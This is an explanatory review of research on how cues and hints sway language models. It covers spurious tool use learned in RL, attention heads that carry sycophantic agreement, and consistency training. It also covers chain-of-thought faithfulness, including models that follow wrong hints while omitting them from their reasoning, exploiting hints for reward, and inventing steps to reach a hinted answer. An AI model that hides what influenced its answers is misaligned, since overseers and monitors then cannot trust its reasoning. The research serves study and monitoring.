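An agent that can search the web or run Python also chooses between two options. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which search helps, and 500 math problems, for which Python helps. In some runs, they added a tag to every factual question, such as a label resembling a reference to a web index. The tag gave no information about whether the agent needed to search.

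They then gave the agent math problems with and without the tag. DeepMath has difficult problems, and GSM8K has school-level ones. The table shows how often the agent searched the web.

| Tag | DeepMath, no tag | DeepMath, tag | GSM8K, no tag | GSM8K, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Reference" label | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Instruction on answer format | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

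The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In agents trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time raised searches by at most 1.8 points, so the association must have come mainly from the training.

Needless searches don't always lead to wrong answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. A test score or reward based only on final answers would barely have reflected the change.

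The reverse experiment showed no clear effect. Yang and colleagues put tags that looked like computer code on the math problems in training, then added them to factual questions. The agent's use of Python rose by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in agents that had never trained with the tags. The researchers suggest this is because the agent had learned to use search well but had made little progress with Python. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on math. They conclude that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the agent has learned to use that tool.

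Yang and colleagues swapped the tags to check whether the code tags had failed only because they were poor cues. Code tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. Search tags on math problems still had no meaningful effect on Python use. A strong association seems to have required both a tool the agent used well and a tag whose meaning suited the tool.

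This means that the agent responded to the tag's meaning. It probably already connected phrases like "web index" with searching, and training strengthened the connection. The role of skill is less certain, because the agent learned only one of the two tools. Search and Python differ in many other ways, and each condition had only one training run. An experiment in which the agent learned Python but not search would test the role of skill better.

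The cue also had to be fairly reliable. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-format instruction appeared with a factual question rather than a math problem in training. When it appeared with a factual question 100% of the time, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and zero at 70%. Each level was run only once, so the exact threshold could be due to chance.

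Yang and colleagues removed the effect by rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. The tags then raised searches on math problems by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems held up. However, their results for this reward cover only math, where the agent should not be searching, so an agent that had almost stopped searching altogether would produce the same figures.

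### From planted cues to natural ones

Experiments with planted cues show that a model can learn an association, but not how often models do so from ordinary data. Most of these experiments used a cue that was always right. Natural cues, which usually come from writers' habits or from how someone assembled a dataset, tend to be much weaker. In Niven and Kao's dataset, for example, the word "not" pointed to the right premise with odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

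Comparing odds also helps reconcile two of the results above. Yang and colleagues' tag had no effect at 70%, while Zhang and colleagues' option C had a large one at 75%. With two kinds of question, the tag's odds were 2.3 to 1 at 70% and 4 to 1 at 80%, where it did have an effect. With four options, 75% made C nine times as likely to be right as any other option. These figures don't establish a general threshold, since the models, tasks and training methods differed. A model may also combine many weak cues, as BERT apparently did.

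Natural data usually contain exceptions to a cue, which should help a model learn the content. The study of 37 features found that the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the training set, so a large dataset with 1% exceptions should be safer than a small one with the same share. Marty and colleagues' theory also predicts that more data will lead a model to favour the content if the content predicts the answer more accurately than the cue. But Puli and colleagues' model memorised its exceptions, so developers still have to test on conflict items the model has not seen.

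*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that during reinforcement learning, a model can earn rewards on ordinary multiple-choice questions by guessing or by ruling out weak options. It reports that, as a precaution, the developers of two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, dropped such questions or rewrote them without options. The paper instead tries to keep the format and improve the wrong options, and finds that models can write suitably difficult wrong options themselves.

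Every answer in the always-A training set was correct, so a check for wrong labels would have found nothing. Planted cues are therefore also useful for testing methods of finding natural ones. If a method can't detect a planted cue, whether in the data or in the parts of a model that carry it, its failure to find a cue elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists.

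## What goes on inside the model when a cue changes its answer

Comparing answers with and without a hint can show that the hint changed the answer, but not how. With an open model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can record the numbers the model computes while answering, change a few of them and see how the answer is affected. Hints suit this method well because deleting the hint leaves the same question for comparison.

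### Patching an attention head

A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, mixes information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the token's numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. The model's answer comes from the last token's list, so a hint earlier in the prompt can affect the answer only if attention heads carry its influence there.

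Activation patching shows which heads do this. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, give the example of a question whose right answer is D, helium. To patch one head, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the question without a hint. The model answers D. Save the head's output at the last token.
2. Add "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and run it again. The model now answers B.
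3. Run the hinted prompt once more, but replace the head's output at the last token with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer returns to D.

If D comes back, the head's output in the hinted run was helping to produce the wrong answer. A patch can also have a partial effect. Let Δ be the model's score for D minus its score for B. The share of the hint's effect that the patch undoes is

(Δ_patched − Δ_hinted) / (Δ_plain − Δ_hinted).

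If Δ is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the patch, the patch undoes (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50% of the hint's effect, which is enough here to restore the right answer.

A head that has nothing to do with hints can still pass this test, because some heads help output whatever letter the model is going to give. To separate these heads from the ones that carry the hint, Chen and colleagues made another version of each question, with no hint but with the letters of two options swapped, so that helium became B. The model's answer again changes from D to B, but B is now correct. Heads that help output any answer should matter in both comparisons, while heads that carry the hint should matter only in the hinted one.

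In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the last token's whole list began to undo the hint's effect at about layer 12. With the letters swapped, the same replacement had almost no effect before layer 17. The hint therefore reached the last token several layers before the answer did. Chen and colleagues traced the hint to a small set of early heads, whose outputs encoded the user's opinion but not the right answer. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the agreement with wrong hints and barely lowered accuracy on questions without hints. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread across more heads.

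### Eight heads and four kinds of hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, asked whether different kinds of hint work through the same attention heads. They tested four: a user's suggestion, a made-up earlier reply in which the model picked the wrong option, an off-topic fact about that option, and a solved example that repeated the question with a wrong answer. The models followed harmful hints between 4% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the hint.

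They ranked heads by how many switched answers each restored when patched alone, then patched the best ones together, mostly on switches they had not used for the ranking. The table pools all four kinds of hint.

| Model | Answers restored by 8 heads | Answers restored by 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

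Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In a fifth model, Gemma-2-2b, seven heads restored 80% of the answers that a user's suggestion had changed. Qwen-2.5-14B is the largest model in this test and the clearest exception, so a few heads may not account for most switches in a much larger model.

Gupta and colleagues chose eight heads using three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth, because a set of eight could otherwise score well by including two heads for each kind. The chosen heads restored 81% to 98% of the answers in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B.

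These heads are enough to undo most answer changes, but no single head seems to be necessary. In four of the five models, turning off the most effective head lowered harmful-cue following by at most one percentage point more than turning off a random head. Chen and colleagues reported larger effects from single heads in Llama, but they counted only questions on which the hint had already worked. Accuracy on those questions starts at zero, so any disturbance can only raise it.

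### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues call an attention head a reader if its largest attention weight from the last token is usually on the letter of the hinted option. They call a head a writer if patching it restores many answers but its largest weight is usually on some other token. The names imply that readers pick up the hinted letter and writers then pass it on to the answer.

The evidence for this sequence is weak. Gupta and colleagues tested it only in Gemma-2-2b, where patching three readers restored 17 of 76 answers. When they held the writers at their hinted values, the same patch restored only 1, which is expected if the readers act through the writers. But patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10 answers, and only 3 with the writers held, so the writers pass on the effects of other heads too, not just those of the readers.

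A reader head's attention is also a poor measure of how much the model uses the hint. The hinted letter appears elsewhere in the prompt, such as beside its option, and a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. On questions with no hint, reader heads in two models gave their largest weight to a particular wrong letter 22% to 47% of the time when the model then chose that letter, and 4% of the time when it answered correctly. The patching results don't depend on this measure.

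### Before assistant training

Gupta and colleagues found that the heads were already in the base model, which developers train to continue text before fine-tuning it on examples of an assistant's replies. One common explanation for cue-following is that later training on human preferences teaches the model to agree with people, but the heads were there before that training.

Most base models readily followed cues in plain text. The usual comparison hides this because it tests both base and assistant models in chat format, where many base models rarely answer correctly even without a cue, leaving few correct answers for a harmful cue to change. On matched questions in chat format, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed 0% of harmful cues and the assistant version followed 47.5%. In plain text, the base model followed 75.1% and the assistant version 58.4%. Assistant training significantly lowered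 harmful-cue following in four of the six models tested in plain text. It seemed to raise it in OLMo-2, from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when answers were scored from the text the model wrote instead of the probabilities it gave each answer letter.

Another test restored some of the base model's weights in the reader and writer heads of Tulu-3, an assistant version of Llama. Tulu-3 then chose the hinted option on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before. Assistant training had therefore not put the habit of following hints into those weights, but it could still have changed the rest of the network, which supplies these heads with their input.

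If the heads already exist, a model may need little training to use them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. On 400 hinted prompts that had misled Llama's assistant version, the new models chose the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time. Tulu, after training on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Patching the eight heads from the earlier experiment restored 54% to 73% of the switched answers. Even training on 200 examples of computer code raised the rate of hinted answers to between 81% and 91%.

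The models trained on 200 examples were also worse at the questions, getting 48% to 54% right without a hint, compared with Tulu's 73%, which may have made them easier to sway. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, hints raised the probability of the hinted option by 47 percentage points in both cases. The most likely explanation is that the examples taught the base model to answer questions in chat format, and its existing tendency to follow hints carried over.

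Even without training, eight ordinary exchanges at the start of the prompt had part of the same effect. Hints then changed 46% of the base model's answers on 41 items that it got right without a hint. When the same exchanges had no chat markers, hints changed none of the answers. The 41 items came from only 11 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### The final stage of reinforcement learning

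Copies of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 from several stages of training are public. Gupta and colleagues compared each model before and after its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong option it named. This effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. They ranged from 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, where the last stage had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

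To find where the effect of a user's suggestion had changed between the earlier and later versions of each model, researchers swapped the two versions' attention weights in six middle layers. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the swap moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

The researchers' first check on this result failed because some random sets of six layers moved the effect in Tulu almost as much. Those sets turned out to include the layer with Tulu's main writer. They then drew 20 new sets for each model that avoided all the layers they suspected, and none moved the effect by more than 30%. This second check is weaker confirmation because it used the same questions on which they had noticed the problem. In all, they list thirteen criteria they set in advance and did not meet.

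A model trained with reinforcement learning can be harder to sway than Tulu. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model, and hints moved it about 15 points less.

### Confidence and other kinds of answer

A model that weighs evidence should be harder to sway when it is confident. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this. If we pair a question where the cue swayed the model with one where it didn't, the model had been less confident on the first about 69% of the time. But when they raised a model's confidence by adjusting its internal values, the model followed harmful cues less often in only about half of the settings they tried.

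Having the model reason before answering helped more, especially when it could work out the answer. Reasoning reduced how often Tulu-3-8B followed harmful cues from 84% to 10% on arithmetic questions, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

The heads matter much less when the model writes an answer in words. On open trivia questions, patching them restored 15.6% of the switched answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama, it restored 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Chen and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 early heads that mattered most for Llama's multiple-choice answers were also in the top 10 for trivia. Both findings can be true, because Chen and colleagues compared which heads had the largest effects, not how many answers a patch restored, and the heads with the largest effects in both formats may still account for little of what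 happens in one of them. The two groups also studied partly different heads.

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" names no option for a head to pick up. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads then suppressed the model's first answer. Gupta and colleagues also tested challenges after a correct answer, and restored 75% of the abandoned answers in Gemma-2-2b but only 44% in Llama.

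### Turning the hint down

Finding the heads does not show whether the model was wrong to use the hint, since the same heads may also carry good advice. But Gemma-2-2b did follow hints that deserved no weight. When a user wrote "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option, the model chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the hint.

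Gupta and colleagues cut the weight that every head gave the hint to a tenth of its normal level. In Gemma-2-2b, this removed 75% of the wrong answers that a wrong hint added, but also 76% of the right answers that a correct hint added. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

### Training a model to answer the same way with and without a hint

Consistency training tries to achieve something similar by changing the model itself. The model learns to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a hint. In a companion study, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B:

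- BCT fine-tunes the model on hinted prompts, using its own answers to the unhinted prompts as the targets.
- ACT makes the model's internal values on the hinted prompt resemble those on the unhinted one.
- AttCT does the same for attention weights.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted letter equally often with and without the hint.

All four reduced harmful-cue following for the kind of hint used in training, from 49.0% to between 9.1% and 25.7% in Gemma and from 55.5% to between 4.2% and 35.0% in Llama. RMCT had the largest effect in both models. In Gemma, however, it also led the model to answer D on 54% of questions without a hint, and a model that mostly answers D will not follow most hints toward other letters.

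The effect on five other kinds of hint was smaller. In Llama, BCT left their average harmful-cue following unchanged at 42.1%.

The researchers then took questions that the model got wrong without a hint and added a hint toward either the correct option or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model chose the hinted option before and after training, with the hint placed before the options.

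| Model and method | Correct hint, before | Correct hint, after | Wrong hint, before | Wrong hint, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% | 6% | 57% | 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% | 9% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% | 11% | 56% | 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% | 18% | 57% | 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
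| Llama, RMCT | 58% | 5% | 56% | 5% |

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Earlier evaluations of these methods used only wrong hints, and by that test all of these results would count as successes.

### Why the objective predicts this

Consistency training rewards a model for choosing the hinted option as often as it would without the hint, whether or not that option is right. Suppose a model gives the right option a 20% chance on a four-option question, and the hint naming that option comes from a source that is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the hint multiplies the odds by 27, from 0.25 to 6.75, so the model should now give the option an 87% chance, but consistency training pushes it back toward 20%.

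Hints were also unreliable in the training data. Only 239 of the 1,213 hints were correct, about 20%. Random guessing on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so a hint this unreliable is slight evidence against the option it names. BCT often trained the model to reject even correct hints, because the training target was the answer the model gave without the hint. That answer differed from the correct hint on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

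Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing BCT's targets according to whether the hint was right. One version kept the model's right answers, corrected its wrong answers when the hint was correct, and dropped the other questions. In Gemma, this version reduced the influence of correct hints by 24 percentage points, compared with 38 under ordinary BCT, but it also reduced the influence of wrong hints by less (23 points, compared with 30). Gupta and colleagues see a method used by Qian Wang and colleagues as more promising. It used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. The resulting models still performed well when the hint was right.

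Some of BCT's benefit may have little to do with hints. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to prompts without hints reduced harmful-cue following two-thirds as much as BCT did, for the kind of hint used in BCT's training. The same fine-tuning made Llama follow hints more.

### Moving the hint

Every hint in training came before the question. The table shows how much of Llama's tendency to follow harmful cues each method removed, both when the hint came before the question and when it appeared elsewhere. A negative figure means the trained model followed wrong hints more than the original did.

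| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Among hints that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the hint came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Later hints were stronger to begin with, but that doesn't explain this difference.

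Spreading the training hints over all four positions helped BCT with hints at the end of the prompt, where it removed 55% of Llama's following of harmful cues. It removed only 38% when the hint came before the question. Correct hints still lost at least as much influence as wrong ones.

The reader and writer heads still affected answers after training. Patching them corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%. For ACT and AttCT, the change was mostly in earlier layers. Copying the trained attention weights from a block of layers before these heads into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying weights from layers after them reproduced at most 8%. The training seems to have weakened the hint's signal before it reached the heads, so hints that the training did not cover could still influence answers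 through them.

The researchers recorded 27 predictions before running the experiments, and 14 held. Those 14 included the predictions that correct hints would lose influence and that the same heads would carry the remaining errors.

### When following an association is the task

A model sometimes has to follow an association that means nothing outside the prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a dozen labeled sentences, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and then had them label a new sentence. Ordinary English doesn't link "bar" with complaints, so the models could learn the link only from the examples.

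In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the list of numbers that represents the label after it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers compare its class with the classes stored at the earlier labels and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call the middle-layer heads writers and the later ones readers. These names don't match the ones Gupta and colleagues use.

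They tested this by changing the class of an example sentence, then patching the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. The patch reproduced 60% of the change's effect. Again, no single head was necessary. Removing twenty readers together roughly halved the odds of the right label against the wrong one, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference. Another two dozen heads, which they call brakes, push against the most recent label. Without them, the model tended to repeat the last label.

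The model also needs evidence of a pattern to follow. It gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example of each label, and 96% of the time with six of each. Gao and Gao found an internal signal of whether any label had appeared twice. When they added this signal to a prompt without repeated labels, the readers' attention shifted away from the first token, where it usually rests, and toward the matching labels.

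They then trained small transformers from scratch to see when such a signal develops. It didn't appear when the examples were always a reliable guide, but when the right answer could be predicted only if a label had repeated, it appeared in all four models that learned the task. Training can therefore teach a network when to use an association as well as how, provided the training data include cases where using it fails.

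In this task, the examples are the content, because they determine which label is right. The ordinary meaning of a label can act as a cue. Gao and Gao tested this with sentences about animals and food, among other topics, first using the natural words as labels and then exchanging them, so that sentences about animals had the label "food". They measured the model's preference for the right label as the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the wrong label. In Qwen3-4B, the average was 5.40 with the natural labels and 0.35 with the exchanged ones. If *R* is the influence of the examples and *P* the influence of the words' meanings, then

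*R* + *P* = 5.40 and *R* − *P* = 0.35,

which gives *R* = 2.87 and *P* = 2.52, allowing for rounding. The heads that follow the examples account for *R*, while most of *P* comes from elsewhere in the network.

Both influences grew with model size, but *R* grew faster. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), *R* and the other influence were almost equal, at 1.07 and 1.10 respectively, so when the labels were exchanged the model had no clear preference between them. In the 8-billion-parameter model they were 3.90 and 2.85, and with exchanged labels the model gave the right label nearly three times the probability of the wrong one.

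## What the model's written reasoning reveals about cues

Most leading AI companies keep their models' internal values private, so outsiders can't patch attention heads in them. Reading the chain of thought a model writes before it answers is much easier. If a hint changed the answer, the hint may appear in that reasoning.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on prompts that contained cues. In some prompts, they reordered the options in the solved examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as A. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations did not mention the pattern. When the cue pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for that option.

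Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This is hard to check in general, because nobody knows everything that went into the answer. With a planted cue, the experimenter knows one cause and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Counting mentions

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared the written reasoning of three reasoning models with that of seven ordinary chatbots. They asked each model MMLU questions with and without a cue and kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued option. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's effect on the answer, which required more than repeating the cue's words.

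| Cue | Best ordinary model | Qwen (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| A black square beside one option | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| A made-up earlier answer by the model | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

For the black-square cue, the prompt began with easy solved questions in which a square marked every right answer. The new question also had a square beside one option. In one case, Gemini reasoned in favor of A but then wrote, "I need to select the option marked with the black square." When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models described its effect in close to 0% of the cases where they switched answers.

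Some switches to the cued option may have happened by chance, in which case reasoning that left out the cue would be accurate. The models changed 1% to 5% of their answers by chance, while the cues typically changed 10% to 30%. If 5% of answers changed by chance and a third of those landed on the cued option, chance would explain about one in six switches at the 10% rate. But chance can't explain why even the best model didn't mention the black square in 65% of its switches.

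Chua and Evans suggest that training made the ordinary chatbots less likely to mention cues. Developers of these chatbots often use reward models that score the whole reply, including the reasoning. A reward model has no information that the answer has switched, so it may mark down a mention of the cue as a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's rewards, by contrast, depended mainly on the final answer. When the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of replies, it gave higher scores to those that left out the cue. This is indirect evidence, since GPT-4o stood in for reward models the researchers could not access.

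Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young, who later repeated the test on other models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

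### Thinking text and final answers

Young's *Lie to Me*, whose switching rates appeared earlier, used the same six kinds of hint:

- an opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a visual marker
- an answer in the question's metadata
- grading code that contained the answer
- a note about unauthorized access to the answer

Across the 12 open models, acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

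Reasoning models produce two texts, a long "thinking" text and the answer that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
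| Neither | 11.8% |

In two-thirds of these cases, the answer alone showed no sign of the hint. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking contained hint-related words in 93% of its 819 cases, but none of its answers did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate in the first study, yet in 92.5% of its cases here, these words appeared only in its thinking.

A keyword is weak evidence that a model acknowledged a hint, so these figures need some care. The keywords included "pattern", "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which may appear for other reasons, especially in a long thinking text. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 97.6% of cases contained a keyword somewhere, but a language model that checked the reasoning in the first study found acknowledgment of such hints only 53.9% of the time. Young also counted every answer that matched the wrong hint, including those the model might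 have given without it.

Hint-related words appeared in 87.8% of thinking texts and 32.8% of answers. This gap is better evidence for Young's conclusion that models systematically leave hints out of their answers than the rarity of answer-only mentions, which Young cites. Hint-related words appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases, compared with the 4.0% expected if mentions in the two texts were independent. But thinking-only cases were also less common than independence would predict, at 55.4% rather than 59%. Both figures are below expectation because cases with a mention in one text were more likely to have one in the other.

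### Do hint tests still work?

Anthropic said in some of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that hint tests were no longer useful because newer Claude models rarely followed hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed this in 2026 after repeating Chen's test on 30 models, ten of them versions of Claude. All of them followed wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. A user's opinion hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model followed a wrong visual marker on 24% of questions, and grading code had an even larger effect.

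All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Correct hints appear only on questions that the model got wrong the first time, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without help. After Redwood Research removed the questions that a model ever got right in repeated tries, the median gap fell to 19 points. Young cites a larger gap from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

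The newest GPT-5.6 models in Redwood's test followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned the hints. However, OpenAI shows only a summary of these models' reasoning, and the summary may leave out mentions of the hints.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on which model judges the reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it found acknowledgment much more often than Chen and colleagues had reported. The older Claude 3 Opus, judging the same reasoning, gave a figure close to theirs. R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than in the original test, and Redwood could not explain why. An AI system ran most of the replication, and its human supervisor was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

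OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test that also counts false alarms. A monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads Astra's reasoning and judges, for example, whether a hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, so a monitor that flagged every answer would score zero.

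On average across these and other monitoring tasks, Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's reasoning remained less informative even when it was longer. The opinion changed how often Astra gave each answer, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's data, models mentioned cues more often in their thinking than in their final answers, so a reader has to check both.

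### Where the model finds the cue

In all these tests, the cue was in the prompt. A model that works as an agent also reads emails, files and search results, which may contain cues. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location matters. They asked 15 open models about disputed issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and put a cue about the user's preference in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The cue either stated the preference or implied it through material such as emails or browsing history.

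Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool result than from a user message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The researchers then measured the share of all analysed replies that matched the preference without stating such a decision. This share was higher for every model when the information came from a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in this share between tool results and user messages by at most 7 percentage points.

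Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance. Each preference had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. A model that ignored the user when picking a side would match about half the time, and there would be no tailoring to mention in its reasoning. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. But if information from tools had less effect on the answers, more of those matches would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

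### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning isn't unfaithful just because it fails to mention a hint. A network combines many influences at once, and a short text has to leave some out. The reasoning may therefore be incomplete but accurate about the influences it describes.

They first confirmed that the written reasoning of three small models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the models switched answers. They then replaced the reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots to test whether it had affected the answer. In many of their settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and with the black-square hint the rate reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. The reasoning had therefore contributed to some of the answers even though it did not mention the hint.

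If hints go unmentioned because space is short, trying repeatedly should eventually produce a mention. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 replies to each question and defined a measure called faithful@k. Suppose *n* of the replies switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* replies drawn from the *n* mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

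where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More samples hardly helped when the hint was black squares or an answer hidden in metadata. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with more samples on all three hints, but most with the professor's hint.

Faithful@k can be high even when few replies mention the hint. If 4 of 40 switched replies mention it, faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%. Someone who reads one reply, as users normally do, would see no mention of the hint nine times out of ten.

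Zaman and Srivastava consider whether the measure just picks out occasional lucky replies. They argue that luck should raise the scores similarly for every kind of hint, which did not happen. But a very low rate of mentions would also produce a nearly flat line. If a model mentions a hint once per thousand replies, the chance of finding at least one mention in 16 replies is 1.6%. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the models were unable to mention the hidden markers or did so extremely rarely.

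The other main test, causal mediation analysis, separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a 10% chance when it has the question without the hint and the reasoning it wrote for that version.

- Direct effect: Add the hint but keep the original reasoning. If the chance rises to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points.
- Indirect effect: Leave the hint out, but substitute the reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the hint. If the chance rises to 55%, the indirect effect is 45 points.

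The researchers applied this to reasoning that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was generally larger than the direct effect for black squares and smaller for metadata. (The language model that decided whether reasoning mentioned a hint was unreliable: only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of those that existed. The researchers repeated the three-dots test on reasoning without any hint-related words and reached the same conclusion.)

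An indirect effect shows that the reasoning helped produce the answer, but it doesn't help a reader notice the hint. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it. Reasoning like this could have a large indirect effect, because anyone who accepted the 0.8 would arrive at 4. But it would mislead a reader about where the answer came from.

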